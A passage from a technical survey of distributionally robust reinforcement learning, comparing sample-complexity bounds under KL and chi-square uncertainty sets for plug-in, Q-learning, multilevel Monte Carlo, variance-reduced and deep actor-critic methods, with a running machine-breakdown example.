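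Bounds that include p_min have improved a lot. The next table compares them at γ = 0.99, p_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, for a problem with 1,000 states. It leaves out the common factor SA/ε², constants and logarithms, and converts the finite-horizon result of Xu and colleagues to the discounted setting. Ordinary, non-robust learning needs 10⁶ on this scale.

| Result | Factor multiplying SA/ε² | Value |
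|---|---|---|
| Yang, Zhang and Zhang | S / (p_min² δ² (1−γ)⁴) | 10¹⁹ |
| Xu and colleagues | 1 / (p_min² δ² (1−γ)⁴) | 10¹⁶ |
| Shi and Chi | 1 / (p_min δ (1−γ)⁴) | 10¹² |
| Li and colleagues | 1 / (p_min (1−γ)⁴) | 10¹⁰ |
| Wang and colleagues | see the next part | 1.7 × 10⁷ |

Shi and Chi obtained their bound in 2022 while studying learning from logged data. Their bound and the two above it increase without limit as δ approaches zero, a flaw shared by Yang, Zhang and Zhang's chi-square bound. The KL bounds increase because their proofs multiply the error in the logarithm by λ, which can be very large when δ is small. But when λ is large, the weights exp(−V/λ) are nearly equal for all next states, and the sampling errors nearly cancel. If a proof accounts for this, the error is proportional to the range of V and does not depend on the radius δ.

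### State-rectangular sets

The bound by Li and colleagues applies to state-rectangular sets, where the actions in a state share one divergence budget and the best policy may be randomised. Yang, Zhang and Zhang's earlier KL bound for these sets grew with S²A² because their proof had to cover every randomised policy.

Li and colleagues avoid this by controlling relative errors in the estimated probabilities. With N draws per pair, every estimated probability is within a relative error of about 1/√(N p_min) of the true one, up to a logarithmic factor. The average inside the KL dual then has the same relative accuracy for every policy at once. This gives an error of about 1/((1−γ)√(N p_min)) in a single robust Bellman update, because values can be as large as 1/(1−γ). Repeated updates can multiply it by another 1/(1−γ). Squaring the result gives

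SA / (p_min (1−γ)⁴ ε²)

samples, up to logarithmic factors. The bound holds at every radius and also when the reward depends on the next state, as it does for a shop whose income depends on demand. The proof also needs at least (12/p_min) log(4S²A/η) draws per pair, where η is the allowed chance of failure.

The same bound applies to a family of divergences that includes chi-square (up to a factor of 2 in the radius) and approaches KL at one end. For chi-square with a separate ball at each state-action pair, however, the bounds of Shi and colleagues do not contain p_min. Yang, Zhang and Zhang's earlier chi-square bound for state-rectangular sets also omits p_min, but it grows with S²A³.

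In an inventory problem with γ = 0.9, Li and colleagues found that the error in the estimated value fell as 1/√N for both KL and chi-square. In a second experiment, they raised the number of states and then the number of actions from 10 to 1,000, with a fixed number of draws per pair. The error, divided by log(SA), did not increase. These experiments support the dependence on S, A and ε but do not test the factors 1/p_min and 1/(1−γ)⁴, which account for most of the samples required.

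### The bounds at each radius

Wang and colleagues give upper and lower bounds that together cover every KL radius, for sets with a separate ball at each state-action pair. Their upper bounds are for the plug-in method. These are the results as multiples of the ordinary rate SA/((1−γ)³ε²), without logarithmic factors:

| KL radius | Enough for the plug-in method | Necessary on the hardest problem |
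|---|---|---|
| δ below 1−γ | min{exp(2δ/p_min), 1 + 2√δ/p_min, 2/p_min} + √δ/(1−γ) | 1 |
| δ from 1−γ to 1 | the same | max{1, δe^δ/(1−γ), δ²(1−γ)/p_min} |
| δ from 1 to log(1/p_min) | 1/p_min + e^δ/(1−γ) | the same maximum |

Above log(1/p_min), the ordinary rate is no longer the right unit. About SA/p_min samples are then both necessary and enough, whatever ε is.

Wang and colleagues improve on the fourth power of the horizon by relating the error at each step to the variance of the next value under the worst-case model. This variance cannot be large at every step. Multiplying the largest one-step error by 1/(1−γ) gives a looser bound because it assumes that the error is large at every step.

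For γ = 0.99 and p_min = 0.01, the formulas give these values, again without SA/ε²:

| KL radius | Necessary | Enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 2.0 × 10⁶ |
| 0.01 | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 1.7 × 10⁷ |
| 0.1 | 1.1 × 10⁷ | 9.6 × 10⁷ |
| 1 | 2.7 × 10⁸ | 3.0 × 10⁸ |
| 4.5 | 4.1 × 10¹⁰ | 9.1 × 10⁹ |

At δ = 0.0001, robust learning takes at most a constant factor more data than ordinary learning. The ball is so small that the machine's breakdown chance can rise only from 1% to about 1.14%. The same bound on data holds in general when δ is below both (1−γ)² and p_min. At δ = 1, robust learning takes about 300 times as much data. In the row for 4.5, the necessary number of samples exceeds the sufficient number because the formulas leave out logarithmic factors, so only the order of magnitude is meaningful.

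At δ = 4.7, the radius is above log(100) ≈ 4.6, and about 100 draws per pair are enough, up to a logarithmic factor. With ε = 1, raising the radius from 4.5 to 4.7 reduces the number of draws needed per pair from about 10¹⁰ to a few hundred.

### Where gaps remain

When p_min is at least 1−γ, as in this example, the upper and lower bounds match up to logarithmic factors if δ is below (1−γ)² or above 1. Between these ranges, apart from constants, they differ by a factor of at most √(1/(1−γ)), which is 10 for γ = 0.99.

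The gaps are much wider when p_min is small. With γ = 0.99 and p_min = 10⁻⁶, the lower bound at δ = 1 is 10¹⁰ and the upper bound is 2 × 10¹². At δ = 0.01, the lower bound is 10⁶ and the upper bound is 2 × 10¹¹. Wang and colleagues state that the gap is at most the larger of 1/(1−γ) and (1−γ)/p_min, which is 10⁴ here, but their formulas give a gap of about √(1−γ)/p_min near δ = 1−γ. We therefore do not know how much data a small KL radius requires when some transitions are extremely rare.

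The constants widen the gap between the bounds further. For γ = 0.99, δ = 1 and ε = 0.02, the lower-bound theorem with all its factors shows that a million draws per pair are not enough on the hardest problem. For two states, two actions and 95% confidence, the upper-bound theorem guarantees success with about 5 × 10¹⁷. Wang and colleagues ran no simulations, so their paper gives no evidence of where the true requirement lies between these numbers.

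For the machine, the bounds are far too conservative, as they are under chi-square. With δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the plug-in method chooses wrongly only if its sample contains no breakdowns, because even one breakdown in a billion trials would bring its estimate for fast running below 8.

### Why the cost rises and then collapses

The term e^δ/(1−γ) comes from the same kind of problem as the chi-square lower bound, in which the agent chooses between two actions that may fail to reach a goal state. Wang and colleagues set the failure probability close to e^(−δ), so that the KL ball is almost large enough to make failure certain.

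With γ = 0.99 and δ = 1, suppose the two actions succeed with probabilities of 64% and 65%. Their nominal values are 98.45 and 98.47. In the worst case, their success probabilities fall to 0.29% and 0.77%, and their robust values are 22 and 43. Choosing the wrong action therefore loses 0.02 in nominal value but 21 in robust value. With about 18,000 draws of each action, the difference in success probabilities equals two standard errors.

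A larger radius δ makes the problem harder because the critical failure probability e^(−δ) gets smaller. At δ = 4.5 it is about 1.1%, so the learner has to measure the frequency of a rare failure very precisely. The number of samples needed can grow in this way only until δ reaches log(1/p_min). Beyond that, the ball contains distributions that make even the rarest transitions certain, so the learner only has to find out which next states are possible, as it does above the chi-square threshold.

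Wang and colleagues call this worst-path reinforcement learning, which judges a policy by its lowest possible total reward. They take the sample bound from earlier work on that problem. A learner can use the result directly by planning for the worst next state it has observed for each state-action pair. Running the KL calculation instead is less reliable when δ is just above the threshold. At δ = 4.7, an estimated probability below 0.91% raises the estimated threshold above δ, and an event with a true probability of 1% will often have such an estimate.

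Learning the robust policy takes few samples at such large radii because the objective ignores almost everything the data could show, and the resulting policy is hardly worth learning. At δ = 4.7, fast running has a robust value of 1, and slow running keeps its value of 8 only because its nominal chance of breakdown is zero. If that chance were 0.1%, the worst case at a radius of 7 would be that the machine breaks immediately at either speed. Fast running would then be worth 1 and slow running 0.8, so the robust policy would run the machine fast because it assumes a breakdown either way.

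### Long-run average reward

Discounting suits tasks where early rewards count for more, but the average reward per step may be a better measure for a factory or power system that runs indefinitely. Chen, Wang and Si (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first finite-sample guarantees for robust learning with this objective. The guarantees cover KL and the same family of related divergences, with a separate uncertainty ball for each state-action pair.

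In place of the effective horizon, their bound contains the minorization time t, which measures how quickly the system forgets where it started. Suppose that after m steps, whatever the starting state, the system lands in a state drawn from one common distribution with probability at least b. Then t is the smallest possible value of m/b, taken for the policy that forgets most slowly. The number of samples needed is about

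SA t² / (p_min ε²),

up to logarithmic factors, where ε is now an error in reward per step.

This theory applies only if a broken machine can be repaired, because otherwise the effect of the starting state never fades. If a broken machine returns to service with probability 20% at each step, then t is 5, m is 1, and always running fast earns 0.95 per step on average. For an error of 0.05, the formula gives a million draws per pair, ignoring constants and logarithms.

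One of the two algorithms converts the problem into a discounted one with γ = 1 − 1/√N, solves it with the plug-in method, and divides the resulting value by √N to get a reward per step. The effective horizon grows with N, so a sample bound that scaled with the fourth power of the horizon would make the guarantee useless. But because the starting state matters for only about t steps, the values of different states differ by at most a constant multiple of t, and the discounted problem takes only about SA t²/(p_min (1−γ)² ε²) samples. The other algorithm avoids discounting by adding a probability of 1/√N of jumping to one fixed state at every step, and has the same guarantee. Neither algorithm requires knowing t in advance.

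The guarantee holds only for very small radii. For KL, δ can be at most p_min/(8m²), where m is now the largest number of steps that any policy needs in the definition of t. This limit ensures that every model in the ball takes at most about twice as long as the nominal one to lose its dependence on the starting state. Without a limit, the adversary could make some states unreachable from others. For example, a system might move between a good state with reward 1 and a bad state with reward 0, with probability p each way. A KL radius of log(1/(1−p)), which is about p for small p, lets the adversary keep the system in the bad state forever once it gets there, and the long-run average reward drops from one half to zero.

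For the machine with repairs, the limit is 0.00125. At that radius, the worst-case breakdown chance rises from 1% to about 1.5%. Preparing for a breakdown chance of 5% would require a radius of 0.041, about 33 times the limit, so the theory does not yet cover the mismatch that made robust planning worthwhile for this machine. Chen and colleagues suggest that the constant 8 could be relaxed, but their two-state test problem loses stability at a radius proportional to p_min/m².

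They tested both algorithms on that problem, and the error fell as 1/√N for both KL and chi-square. The dependence on t and p_min is less certain. Ordinary average-reward learning needs samples in proportion to t, not t²/p_min, and no lower bound for KL shows that the extra factors are necessary. Wang and colleagues found that the discounted problem has the ordinary rate when δ is below both p_min and (1−γ)². Since the average-reward theory already keeps δ below p_min, the factor 1/p_min may well be an artifact of the proof.

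*Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Yang, Chen and Chi, 2026) proves upper and lower bounds on the number of samples needed for total variation sets, and the bounds match up to logarithmic factors. They depend on the span H, the largest difference between starting states in the reward collected on the way to the long-run average. If the target accuracy ε is coarse compared with σ times the nominal span, where σ is the total variation radius, the robust problem needs no more samples than the ordinary one. Finer accuracy adds the term SA σH²/ε², with H measured under the robust objective. The bounds do not depend on p_min, because a total variation ball limits how much probability moves regardless of how rare the next state is.

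### KL and chi-square compared

Comparing sample requirements needs a rule for matching the KL radius δ to the chi-square radius σ. The rule σ = 2δ works only for small changes to the distribution. For large radii, 1 + σ = e^δ is a better match, because both balls then become large enough to make an event of probability p certain when e^δ = 1/p.

| Size of the ball | Chi-square | KL |
|---|---|---|
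| Radius below (1−γ)² | Ordinary rate | Ordinary rate, if δ is also below p_min |
| Radius between (1−γ)² and 1 | Bounds differ by up to √(1/(1−γ)) | The same if p_min is at least 1−γ, otherwise a gap of up to about √(1−γ)/p_min |
| Radius from 1 to the threshold for p_min | About σ/(1−γ) times the ordinary rate | Between e^δ/(1−γ) times the ordinary rate and that plus 1/p_min |
| Well above the threshold | About 1/p_min draws per pair | About 1/p_min draws per pair |

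In the third row, the lower bound for KL can also exceed e^δ/(1−γ) when p_min is very small, because of the term δ²(1−γ)/p_min.

If no transition is very rare, the KL and chi-square sets need similar amounts of data. With γ = 0.99 and p_min = 0.01, a KL radius of 1 corresponds to a chi-square radius of 1.72, and the lower bounds on the number of samples are 2.7 × 10⁸ for KL and 1.7 × 10⁸ for chi-square. With p_min = 10⁻⁶, the chi-square bound stays the same, while the KL bound rises to 10¹⁰.

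The extra samples needed under KL uncertainty bring more protection against rare transitions. If a transition has a nominal probability of one in a million, the KL ball of radius 1 allows that probability to rise to 9.5%, while the chi-square ball of radius 1.72 allows only 0.13%. A KL learner therefore has to find such a transition in the simulator, because leaving it out would change the robust value a great deal, whereas a chi-square learner can usually miss it with little effect. A designer who worries about rare failures that are more likely in reality than in the simulator has a reason to choose KL, and can reduce the number of samples needed by sampling more often at the state-action pairs where such failures might occur.

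## Learning without storing a model

The plug-in method stores an estimate of every transition probability, which can mean S²A numbers. Q-learning stores only SA numbers. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, that is 10,000 numbers instead of up to 10 million. For each state-action pair, the learner keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Whenever it draws a next state s′, it moves Q(s, a) a small step towards the target

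r(s, a) + γ max over b of Q(s′, b)

and then discards s′. Researchers call such methods model-free. They also suit problems with too many states for any table, because a neural network can take the place of Q.

In non-robust learning, a single sampled target can be far off, but its average is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, so the errors cancel over many small steps. A robust learner needs a target whose average is the worst-case value over the uncertainty ball. Such a target is hard to construct from a few samples because the worst-case value is a nonlinear function of the nominal distribution.

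### The bias from a few draws

If the learner estimates the next-state distribution from a single draw, all the estimated probability is on the drawn state. A KL ball around that estimate contains no other distribution, so the worst-case value is the value of that state. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2022) point out in *Distributionally Robust Q-Learning* that the robust update with one draw is therefore the ordinary Q-learning update, whatever the radius.

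Two draws from the machine running fast do little better. Let V be the value of a working machine, with δ = 0.05. Both draws show a working machine with probability 98.01%, and the KL dual then gives V. Exactly one draw shows a breakdown with probability 1.98%. The estimated breakdown chance is then 50%, the worst model in the ball raises it to 65.7%, and the dual gives 0.343V. Both draws show a breakdown in the remaining 0.01% of cases, and the dual gives zero. The average estimate is therefore 0.987V. The ordinary average is 0.99V and the true worst case is 0.945V, so two draws make only about 7% of the correction from one to the other.

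The next table shows where Q-learning ends up if it uses a fresh batch of draws for each update and runs forever.

| Draws per update | Average worst-case breakdown chance | Learned value of always running fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 9.17 |
| 2 | 1.31% | 8.94 |
| 10 | 2.03% | 8.45 |
| 100 | 4.29% | 7.21 |
| Exact calculation | 5.51% | 6.68 |

Slow running is worth 8, so a learner that uses 10 draws per update settles on running fast, which is the wrong robust choice. More updates reduce the noise in its estimate but not the bias.

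The bias is always towards optimism for both KL and chi-square balls. If q₁ lies in the ball around p₁ and q₂ in the ball around p₂, then the midpoint of q₁ and q₂ lies in the ball around the midpoint of p₁ and p₂. The worst-case value at the average of several estimates is therefore never higher than the average of their worst-case values. A learner that ignores the bias overestimates how well its policy would do in a bad environment.

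### Multilevel Monte Carlo

Liu and colleagues removed the bias by using a random number of draws. Let F₀ be the average plug-in estimate from one draw, F₁ from two draws, F₂ from four, and so on. These averages approach the true worst case, so the worst case equals F₀ plus the sum of all the increments F₁ − F₀, F₂ − F₁ and so on. The learner picks one increment at random, estimates it, and divides the estimate by the probability of having picked it. It then adds the value of the first next state it drew, which accounts for F₀, so the result's average is exactly the true worst case.

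The learner picks an increment by choosing n with probability g(1−g)ⁿ, where g is between 0 and 1. It then draws 2ⁿ⁺¹ next states, computes the worst case from all of them, and subtracts the average of the worst cases computed from each half. Suppose n = 0 and the two draws show one working and one broken machine. The worst case from both draws is 0.343V, and the two halves give V and 0, which average 0.5V, so the difference is −0.157V. With g = 5/8, the learner divides this by 0.625, the probability of choosing n = 0, to get −0.251V. It then adds the value from the first draw. The final estimate is 0.749V if the working machine came first and −0.251V if the broken one did, even though the quantity being estimated cannot be negative.

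The average number of draws is 2g/(2g−1) when g is above ½ and infinite otherwise. Liu and colleagues proved that their algorithm converges to the robust values only for g below ½, and they gave no convergence rate. Their experiment suggested that larger values would also work. It used a shop that can hold 10 items and faces uniformly distributed daily demand from 0 to 10, with a KL radius of 1 and γ = 0.9. The learned policy was the same for all four values of g they tried. Learning took about 820,000 samples with g = 0.6, compared with 2.4 to 3.0 million for values of 0.5 or slightly less. The robust policy restocks to 7 items when 4 or fewer remain, while the ordinary policy restocks to 8 when 2 or fewer remain. When Liu and colleagues made two neighbouring demand levels more likely than the rest, the robust policy did better in the worst cases, where demand was concentrated between 5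 and 7.

Wang, Si and colleagues (2023), in *A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning*, moved g to between ½ and ¾. Above ½, the average number of draws is finite, and below ¾ the variance of the estimate is finite too. With their choice of g = 5/8, an update takes 10 draws on average, five for the next state and five for the reward, since their ball also covers random rewards. They proved the first finite sample bound for model-free robust learning, about

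SA / ( p_min⁶ δ⁴ (1−γ)⁵ ε² ).

The method still depends on occasional large samples to correct for rare events. For the machine, most of the correction comes from samples large enough to contain breakdowns at roughly their true frequency. With g = 5/8, only about one update in 360 uses 128 draws or more, and the learner multiplies the estimated increment by 575 when it uses 128 draws. The estimates are therefore very noisy when p_min is small.

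The proof also requires δ to be at most about p_min/2. For the machine this is 0.005, which lets the chance of a breakdown rise from 1% to about 2.15%. The algorithm seems to work outside this range. Wang, Si and colleagues tested it on an inventory problem with eight equally likely demand levels and δ = 0.5, which is at least seven times the limit. The error fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of samples. On a four-state problem that is hard for ordinary Q-learning, the growth of the error with the effective horizon suggests that the bound could depend on the fourth power of the horizon instead of the fifth.

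*Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2025) uses a truncated version of the multilevel estimator for long-run average reward under both KL and chi-square uncertainty. Truncation caps the number of levels, which limits the samples each update can take but introduces a small bias that the designer sets according to ε.

### Larger batches and variance reduction

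The same group then dropped the multilevel estimator and accepted a bias small enough not to matter. In the robust Q-learning algorithm of Wang, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Distributionally Robust Q-Learning*, every update draws a batch of n next states for each pair, applies the KL dual to the batch, moves Q towards the result, and discards the batch. After k updates, the error is at most about

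1/((1−γ)³k) + 1/(p_min³(1−γ)²n) + 1/(p_min(1−γ)^2.5 √(nk)),

up to constants and logarithms. The first term is what remains of the starting guess and the last is sampling noise. The middle term is the bias. It shrinks only with the batch size n, so n has to grow as 1/ε. The number of updates k also grows as 1/ε, which gives a total proportional to 1/ε².

This works only if the bias shrinks as 1/n, because repeated updates compound it. If the bias shrank only as 1/√n, as the noise in a single batch does, the total number of samples would grow faster than 1/ε². Wang, Si and colleagues prove the 1/n rate for radii below p_min/24. For the machine, that limit is 0.0004, which lets the breakdown chance rise from 1% to only 1.3%. They describe the constant 24 as a mathematical convenience and argue that small radii are the important case in practice.

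Their second algorithm reduces the noise by working in rounds. At the start of a round, the learner estimates the robust Bellman update of its current table, Q̂, from one large batch. During the round, it uses small batches to estimate only the difference between the updates of the changing table Q and Q̂. It computes both updates from the same draws, so most of the noise cancels while Q is still close to Q̂. Each round halves the error bound, and the large batch quadruples each round. With γ = 0.99, going from the initial bound of 100 to an error of 1 takes seven rounds.

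Variance reduction lowers the bound on the number of samples from SA/(p_min³(1−γ)⁵ε²) to SA/(p_min³(1−γ)⁴ε²), for ε up to 1. Unlike the earlier bounds, these don't depend on the ball's radius δ, so they stay finite as the ball shrinks to the nominal model.

### Comparison with the plug-in method

The table uses γ = 0.99, p_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.0004, a radius at which all the guarantees hold. It omits the factor SA/ε², constants and logarithms. Ordinary learning needs 10⁶ samples on this scale.

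| Method | Bound | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Multilevel Monte Carlo, Wang, Si and colleagues (2023) | 1/(p_min⁶ δ⁴ (1−γ)⁵) | 4 × 10³⁵ |
| Batch Q-learning, Wang, Si and colleagues (2024) | 1/(p_min³ (1−γ)⁵) | 10¹⁶ |
| Variance-reduced Q-learning, Wang, Si and colleagues (2024) | 1/(p_min³ (1−γ)⁴) | 10¹⁴ |
| Plug-in, Li and colleagues | 1/(p_min (1−γ)⁴) | 10¹⁰ |
| Plug-in, Wang, Bastian and colleagues | ordinary rate × (1.1 + √δ/(1−γ)) | 3 × 10⁶ |

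When robust variance-reduced Q-learning appeared, its dependence on the horizon matched the best proved for the plug-in method under KL. Li and colleagues, among others, have since proved better bounds for the plug-in method. It is unclear how much of the remaining gap is due to the algorithms themselves, since no lower bound shows that robust Q-learning needs the factor 1/p_min³. In the non-robust setting, variance-reduced Q-learning is as sample-efficient as the plug-in method.

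The learner saves memory by processing one state-action pair at a time, without ever holding the whole transition table, but the saving is smaller than it looks. For the machine, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the prescribed batch is about 10⁸ draws per update, ignoring constant factors, which is enough to estimate the breakdown probability to one part in a thousand. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL*, argue that methods of this kind in effect estimate the transition probabilities and so are not model-free in the usual sense.

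### Updating from one draw at a time

Another approach keeps running averages of the quantities inside the dual formula, so each update needs only one sampled next state. An expectation such as E_p[exp(−V/λ)] is linear in p, so a single next state gives an unbiased estimate of it. The bias comes from taking the logarithm while the running average is still noisy.

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Single-Trajectory Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, learn the dual variable alongside the values. For a chi-square ball, a convenient form of the dual is

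worst case = max over η of η − √(1+σ) √( E_p[ max(η − V, 0)² ] ).

Besides Q, the learner keeps for each state-action pair an estimate of η and running averages of the shortfall max(η − V, 0) and its square. After each draw, it updates the averages, moves η slightly in the direction that increases the dual, and moves Q slightly towards the resulting target. These updates run on three time scales. The averages change fastest, so each η update uses nearly settled averages, and Q changes slowest, so each Q update uses a nearly optimal η. The rectangular set helps because the best η at one pair does not depend on η at any other.

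For fast running with σ = 0.1, the best η is 9.50. The squared shortfall is 4.9 for a working machine and 90 for a broken one, so the running average jumps at each breakdown. The averages need many hundreds of draws to become steady, and Q has to be updated even more slowly.

Liang and colleagues proved convergence but did not give a rate. *Accelerated Multi-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2024) treats the chi-square version as a system of four coupled equations and obtains a squared error of about 1/t after t steps. This result holds only if the dual satisfies a strong monotonicity condition, roughly that it curves enough around the best η. Assumptions about the uncertainty set beyond those in the standard problem may ensure this.

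Wang and Zhang remove the dual variable altogether. They replace the KL worst case by its small-radius approximation, the average minus √(2δ) standard deviations, and learn the solution of the resulting equation. Their algorithm keeps three numbers for each state-action pair: the value U, a running average m of the next value, and a running average h of its square. After each draw, m and h move at the faster of two speeds. U moves more slowly towards

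r + γm − γ√(2δ) √(h − m² + c),

where c is a tiny constant, such as 10⁻⁶, that keeps the square root smooth when the next value does not vary.

Wang and Zhang prove a central limit theorem for this algorithm. After n steps, the error in U is approximately normally distributed with a standard deviation proportional to 1/√n, and they give a formula for its covariance. In principle, this could give confidence intervals for the learned values, though they leave open how to estimate the covariance while the algorithm runs. The theorem requires a unique best action in every state. If two actions tie, the learner takes the larger of two noisy estimates, and that maximum is not normally distributed.

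In an inventory problem with 16 stock levels, δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.7, the error fell as n^(−0.49), and the predicted 95% region contained 92.8% of 1,000 runs. The theory requires γ(1 + √(2δ)) < 1, which these settings slightly violate. This condition limits δ to about 0.0062 for γ = 0.9 and 0.00005 for γ = 0.99.

The algorithm converges to an approximation of the robust values. The approximation error is at most γδ/(1−γ) times the range of U, and it does not shrink with more data. For the machine with δ = 0.005, the approximate value of running fast is 8.48 and the exact value is 8.38. At δ = 0.05, the approximate value is 7.28 and the exact value is 6.68.

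Once the learner has seen enough breakdowns for the normal approximation to hold, the sampling error of this method does not grow as breakdowns become rarer. In the machine example, the covariance formula gives an error from the standard deviation term of about √(2δ)V/2 divided by the square root of the number of draws, which does not depend on the breakdown probability. But the method achieves this by treating the KL ball like a chi-square ball of radius 2δ, so it loses the extra protection against very rare events that is the main reason to choose KL.

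### Large and continuous state spaces

A robot arm's position and speed are continuous, so no table can hold a value for every state. A neural network can represent Q, but the robust target creates two further problems. First, each state-action pair has its own best dual variable, and solving for it separately at every pair in every training step takes too long. Second, almost no pair occurs twice in a data set of continuous states, so the learner usually has only one next state for each pair. The KL ball around that single sample contains only the distribution that puts all its probability on the observed next state.

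Training a second network g(s, a) to choose λ solves the first problem. Let f(s, a, λ) be the dual objective at one pair. The learner trains g to maximise the average of f(s, a, g(s, a)) over the data, instead of maximising f separately at every pair. If g can be any function, the best average is the same as with separate maximisation, because g can pick the best λ at each pair. A real network cannot represent every function, but an imperfect g, like an inexact search for λ, can only make the values too low, provided that the average inside the dual is accurate.

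Robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI), published by Panaganti, Xu and colleagues in 2022, trains a dual network of this kind from a fixed data set. It avoids the second problem by using a total variation ball, whose dual is linear in the nominal distribution for a fixed dual variable, so one observed next state gives an unbiased estimate. RFQI repeatedly fits the Q network to robust targets computed from the data, as ordinary fitted Q-iteration (FQI) does with ordinary targets.

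### The distributionally robust soft actor-critic

KL balls need several next states for each pair. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DR-SAC*, generate them with a learned model. Their starting point is soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used method that trains a policy network (the actor) and value networks (the critics) and adds a bonus for keeping the policy random. The uncertainty set is a KL ball of radius δ around each pair's next-state distribution, with rewards unchanged. Training uses a fixed data set of transitions, and each step goes as follows:

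1. Update a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate random next states like those in the data for a given state and action.
2. Generate a set of next states for each state-action pair in the training batch.
3. Take five gradient steps on the dual network g, to raise the dual objective averaged over the batch.
4. Update a network for the state value V.
5. Update several Q networks towards the reward plus γ times the KL dual, computed from the generated states with λ = g(s, a).
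6. Update the policy to favour actions with high Q, using the lowest of the Q networks' estimates, and adjust the weight of the randomness bonus.

The learner therefore does store a model, as a network instead of a table. The small-sample bias also remains, because the average inside the logarithm covers a finite number of generated states.

Cui and colleagues tested the method on five simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole), swinging up a pendulum (Pendulum), landing a spacecraft (LunarLander), reaching a target with a two-joint arm (Reacher) and running with a two-legged robot (HalfCheetah). For each task, they collected a million transitions with a trained policy that took random actions 30% to 50% of the time. They trained the methods on these data and then tested them in altered versions of the environment. The baselines were SAC, FQI, RFQI, deep deterministic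 policy gradient (DDPG) and conservative Q-learning (CQL), but not every test included every method.

| Task | Change at test time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Length changed by 20% | 35% better than SAC |
| Cartpole | Noise in observations, standard deviation 0.2 to 0.3 | Over 75% better than SAC and DDPG |
| LunarLander | Engine power changed by 20% | Reward of 240, all others below 180 |
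| LunarLander | Engine power reduced by 30% | 9.8 times the reward of SAC |
| HalfCheetah | Rear joint damping changed by up to 50% | Above 6,300, while SAC falls below 5,950 |

Rewards in LunarLander can be negative, so the ratio of 9.8 mostly means that SAC's score had fallen close to zero. The HalfCheetah result is a gain of about 6%.

The comparison with RFQI has weaknesses. FQI and RFQI did poorly on Pendulum and HalfCheetah even when the environment was unchanged. Cui and colleagues suggest this happened because both methods keep to actions like those in the data, and many of those actions were random. Poor scores on these tasks are therefore weak evidence about robustness. Cui and colleagues also tried several KL radii for each task and kept the one that performed best, then used the same number as RFQI's total variation radius in the tasks where they ran it. A total variation radius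 of 0.75 lets the adversary move three quarters of the probability to the worst next state, so it does not correspond to a KL radius of 0.75.

The saving in training time is clearer. On LunarLander, SAC took 16 minutes, DR-SAC 36, FQI 17 and RFQI 238. RFQI takes 1,000 gradient steps on its dual network for each update. With only 5 steps, it finished in 12 minutes, but its reward in the unchanged environment fell from 201 to 176. On Pendulum, a version of DR-SAC that solved the dual exactly at each state-action pair took 260 minutes instead of 4.7, and its policies were no more robust.

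### Deterministic simulators

In most of these simulators, the same state and action always lead to the same next state. A KL ball around such a transition contains only the transition itself, so an exact robust method would train the same policy as SAC. DR-SAC differs from SAC only because its autoencoder generates a spread of next states where the simulator has one, so a perfect autoencoder would remove the difference.

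The radius therefore doesn't measure distance from the simulator's physics. With δ = 0.5, the radius that Cui and colleagues chose for Pendulum, the KL worst case is about one standard deviation below the average if the values of the generated states are roughly normally distributed. DR-SAC then works much like SAC with a penalty on actions whose outcome the learned model reproduces imprecisely or whose next state has a value that is sensitive to small errors. This penalty may well be useful, and it could explain the gains under changed lengths and noisy observations. The guarantee of a robust value for every environment in the KL ball doesn't explain those gains, because neither change lies in a KL ball around the simulator.

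The amount of caution also depends on the generator. On Pendulum, Cui and colleagues tested sizes from 1 to 50 for the autoencoder's random input and found DR-SAC more robust than SAC for sizes from 5 to 20. Among other generators, a diffusion model did about as well but took at least 4.5 times as long to train, and normalising flows were unstable.

RFQI does not need a noisy model, because a total variation ball around a deterministic transition includes distributions that reach other next states. To give a KL ball a clear meaning, a designer can add known noise to the simulator, for example by randomizing the friction coefficient at every step. The ball then contains models in which unfavourable friction is more common, and its radius again defines a set of environments.

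### Guarantees under function approximation

The robust Bellman operator is still a contraction when Q is a table, and Cui and colleagues prove that their policy updates converge to the best robust policy if there are finitely many actions and every step is exact. The proof does not cover neural networks. They also bound the loss from using an estimated nominal model, but with γ = 0.99 and rewards up to 1, the bound contains a factor of at least e²⁰⁰, or about 10⁸⁷, so it is too weak to be informative. The bound also assumes that the estimated and true models allow the same next states, which is false when a generator spreads a deterministic transition over several next states.

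Stronger results exist when Q is a weighted sum of fixed features. Fitting such a function to the robust targets can undo the contraction, because the Bellman update shrinks the largest error over all states while the fit minimises an average squared error. Mandal, Murthy and Srikant (2025), in *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning*, work around this for chi-square balls by holding the target fixed during each block of updates. A single transition cannot give an unbiased estimate of the square root in the target, so they replace the square root with an optimisation over an extra variable. For example, √x is the minimum of (t + x/t)/2 over t > 0, and this expression is linear in x for any fixed t. Their bound on the distance to the optimal robust Q holds after finitely many steps and for every discount factor, with data from a single run of the system.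 The error cannot vanish unless the features can represent the robust Q. They also test a neural network on a continuous control task, but the theorem covers only the linear case.

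## Learning from logged data and from live interaction

The sample bounds for chi-square and KL sets assume a generative model, which the learner can query at any state and action. Many real systems don't allow such queries. A factory may have only a log of past operation, or it may let the learner run a machine but not put it into a chosen state. Some state-action pairs then get few samples or none. This is a bigger problem for a robust learner than for an ordinary one, because the worst-case model may lead to states that the data hardly cover.

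### Thin coverage in a log

Logged data come from a behaviour policy, the rule that the operators followed at the time. The KL or chi-square ball accounts for the difference between the logged system and the future one. The estimated transition model at the centre of the ball also has an error, which is small for state-action pairs that are common in the log and large for rare ones.

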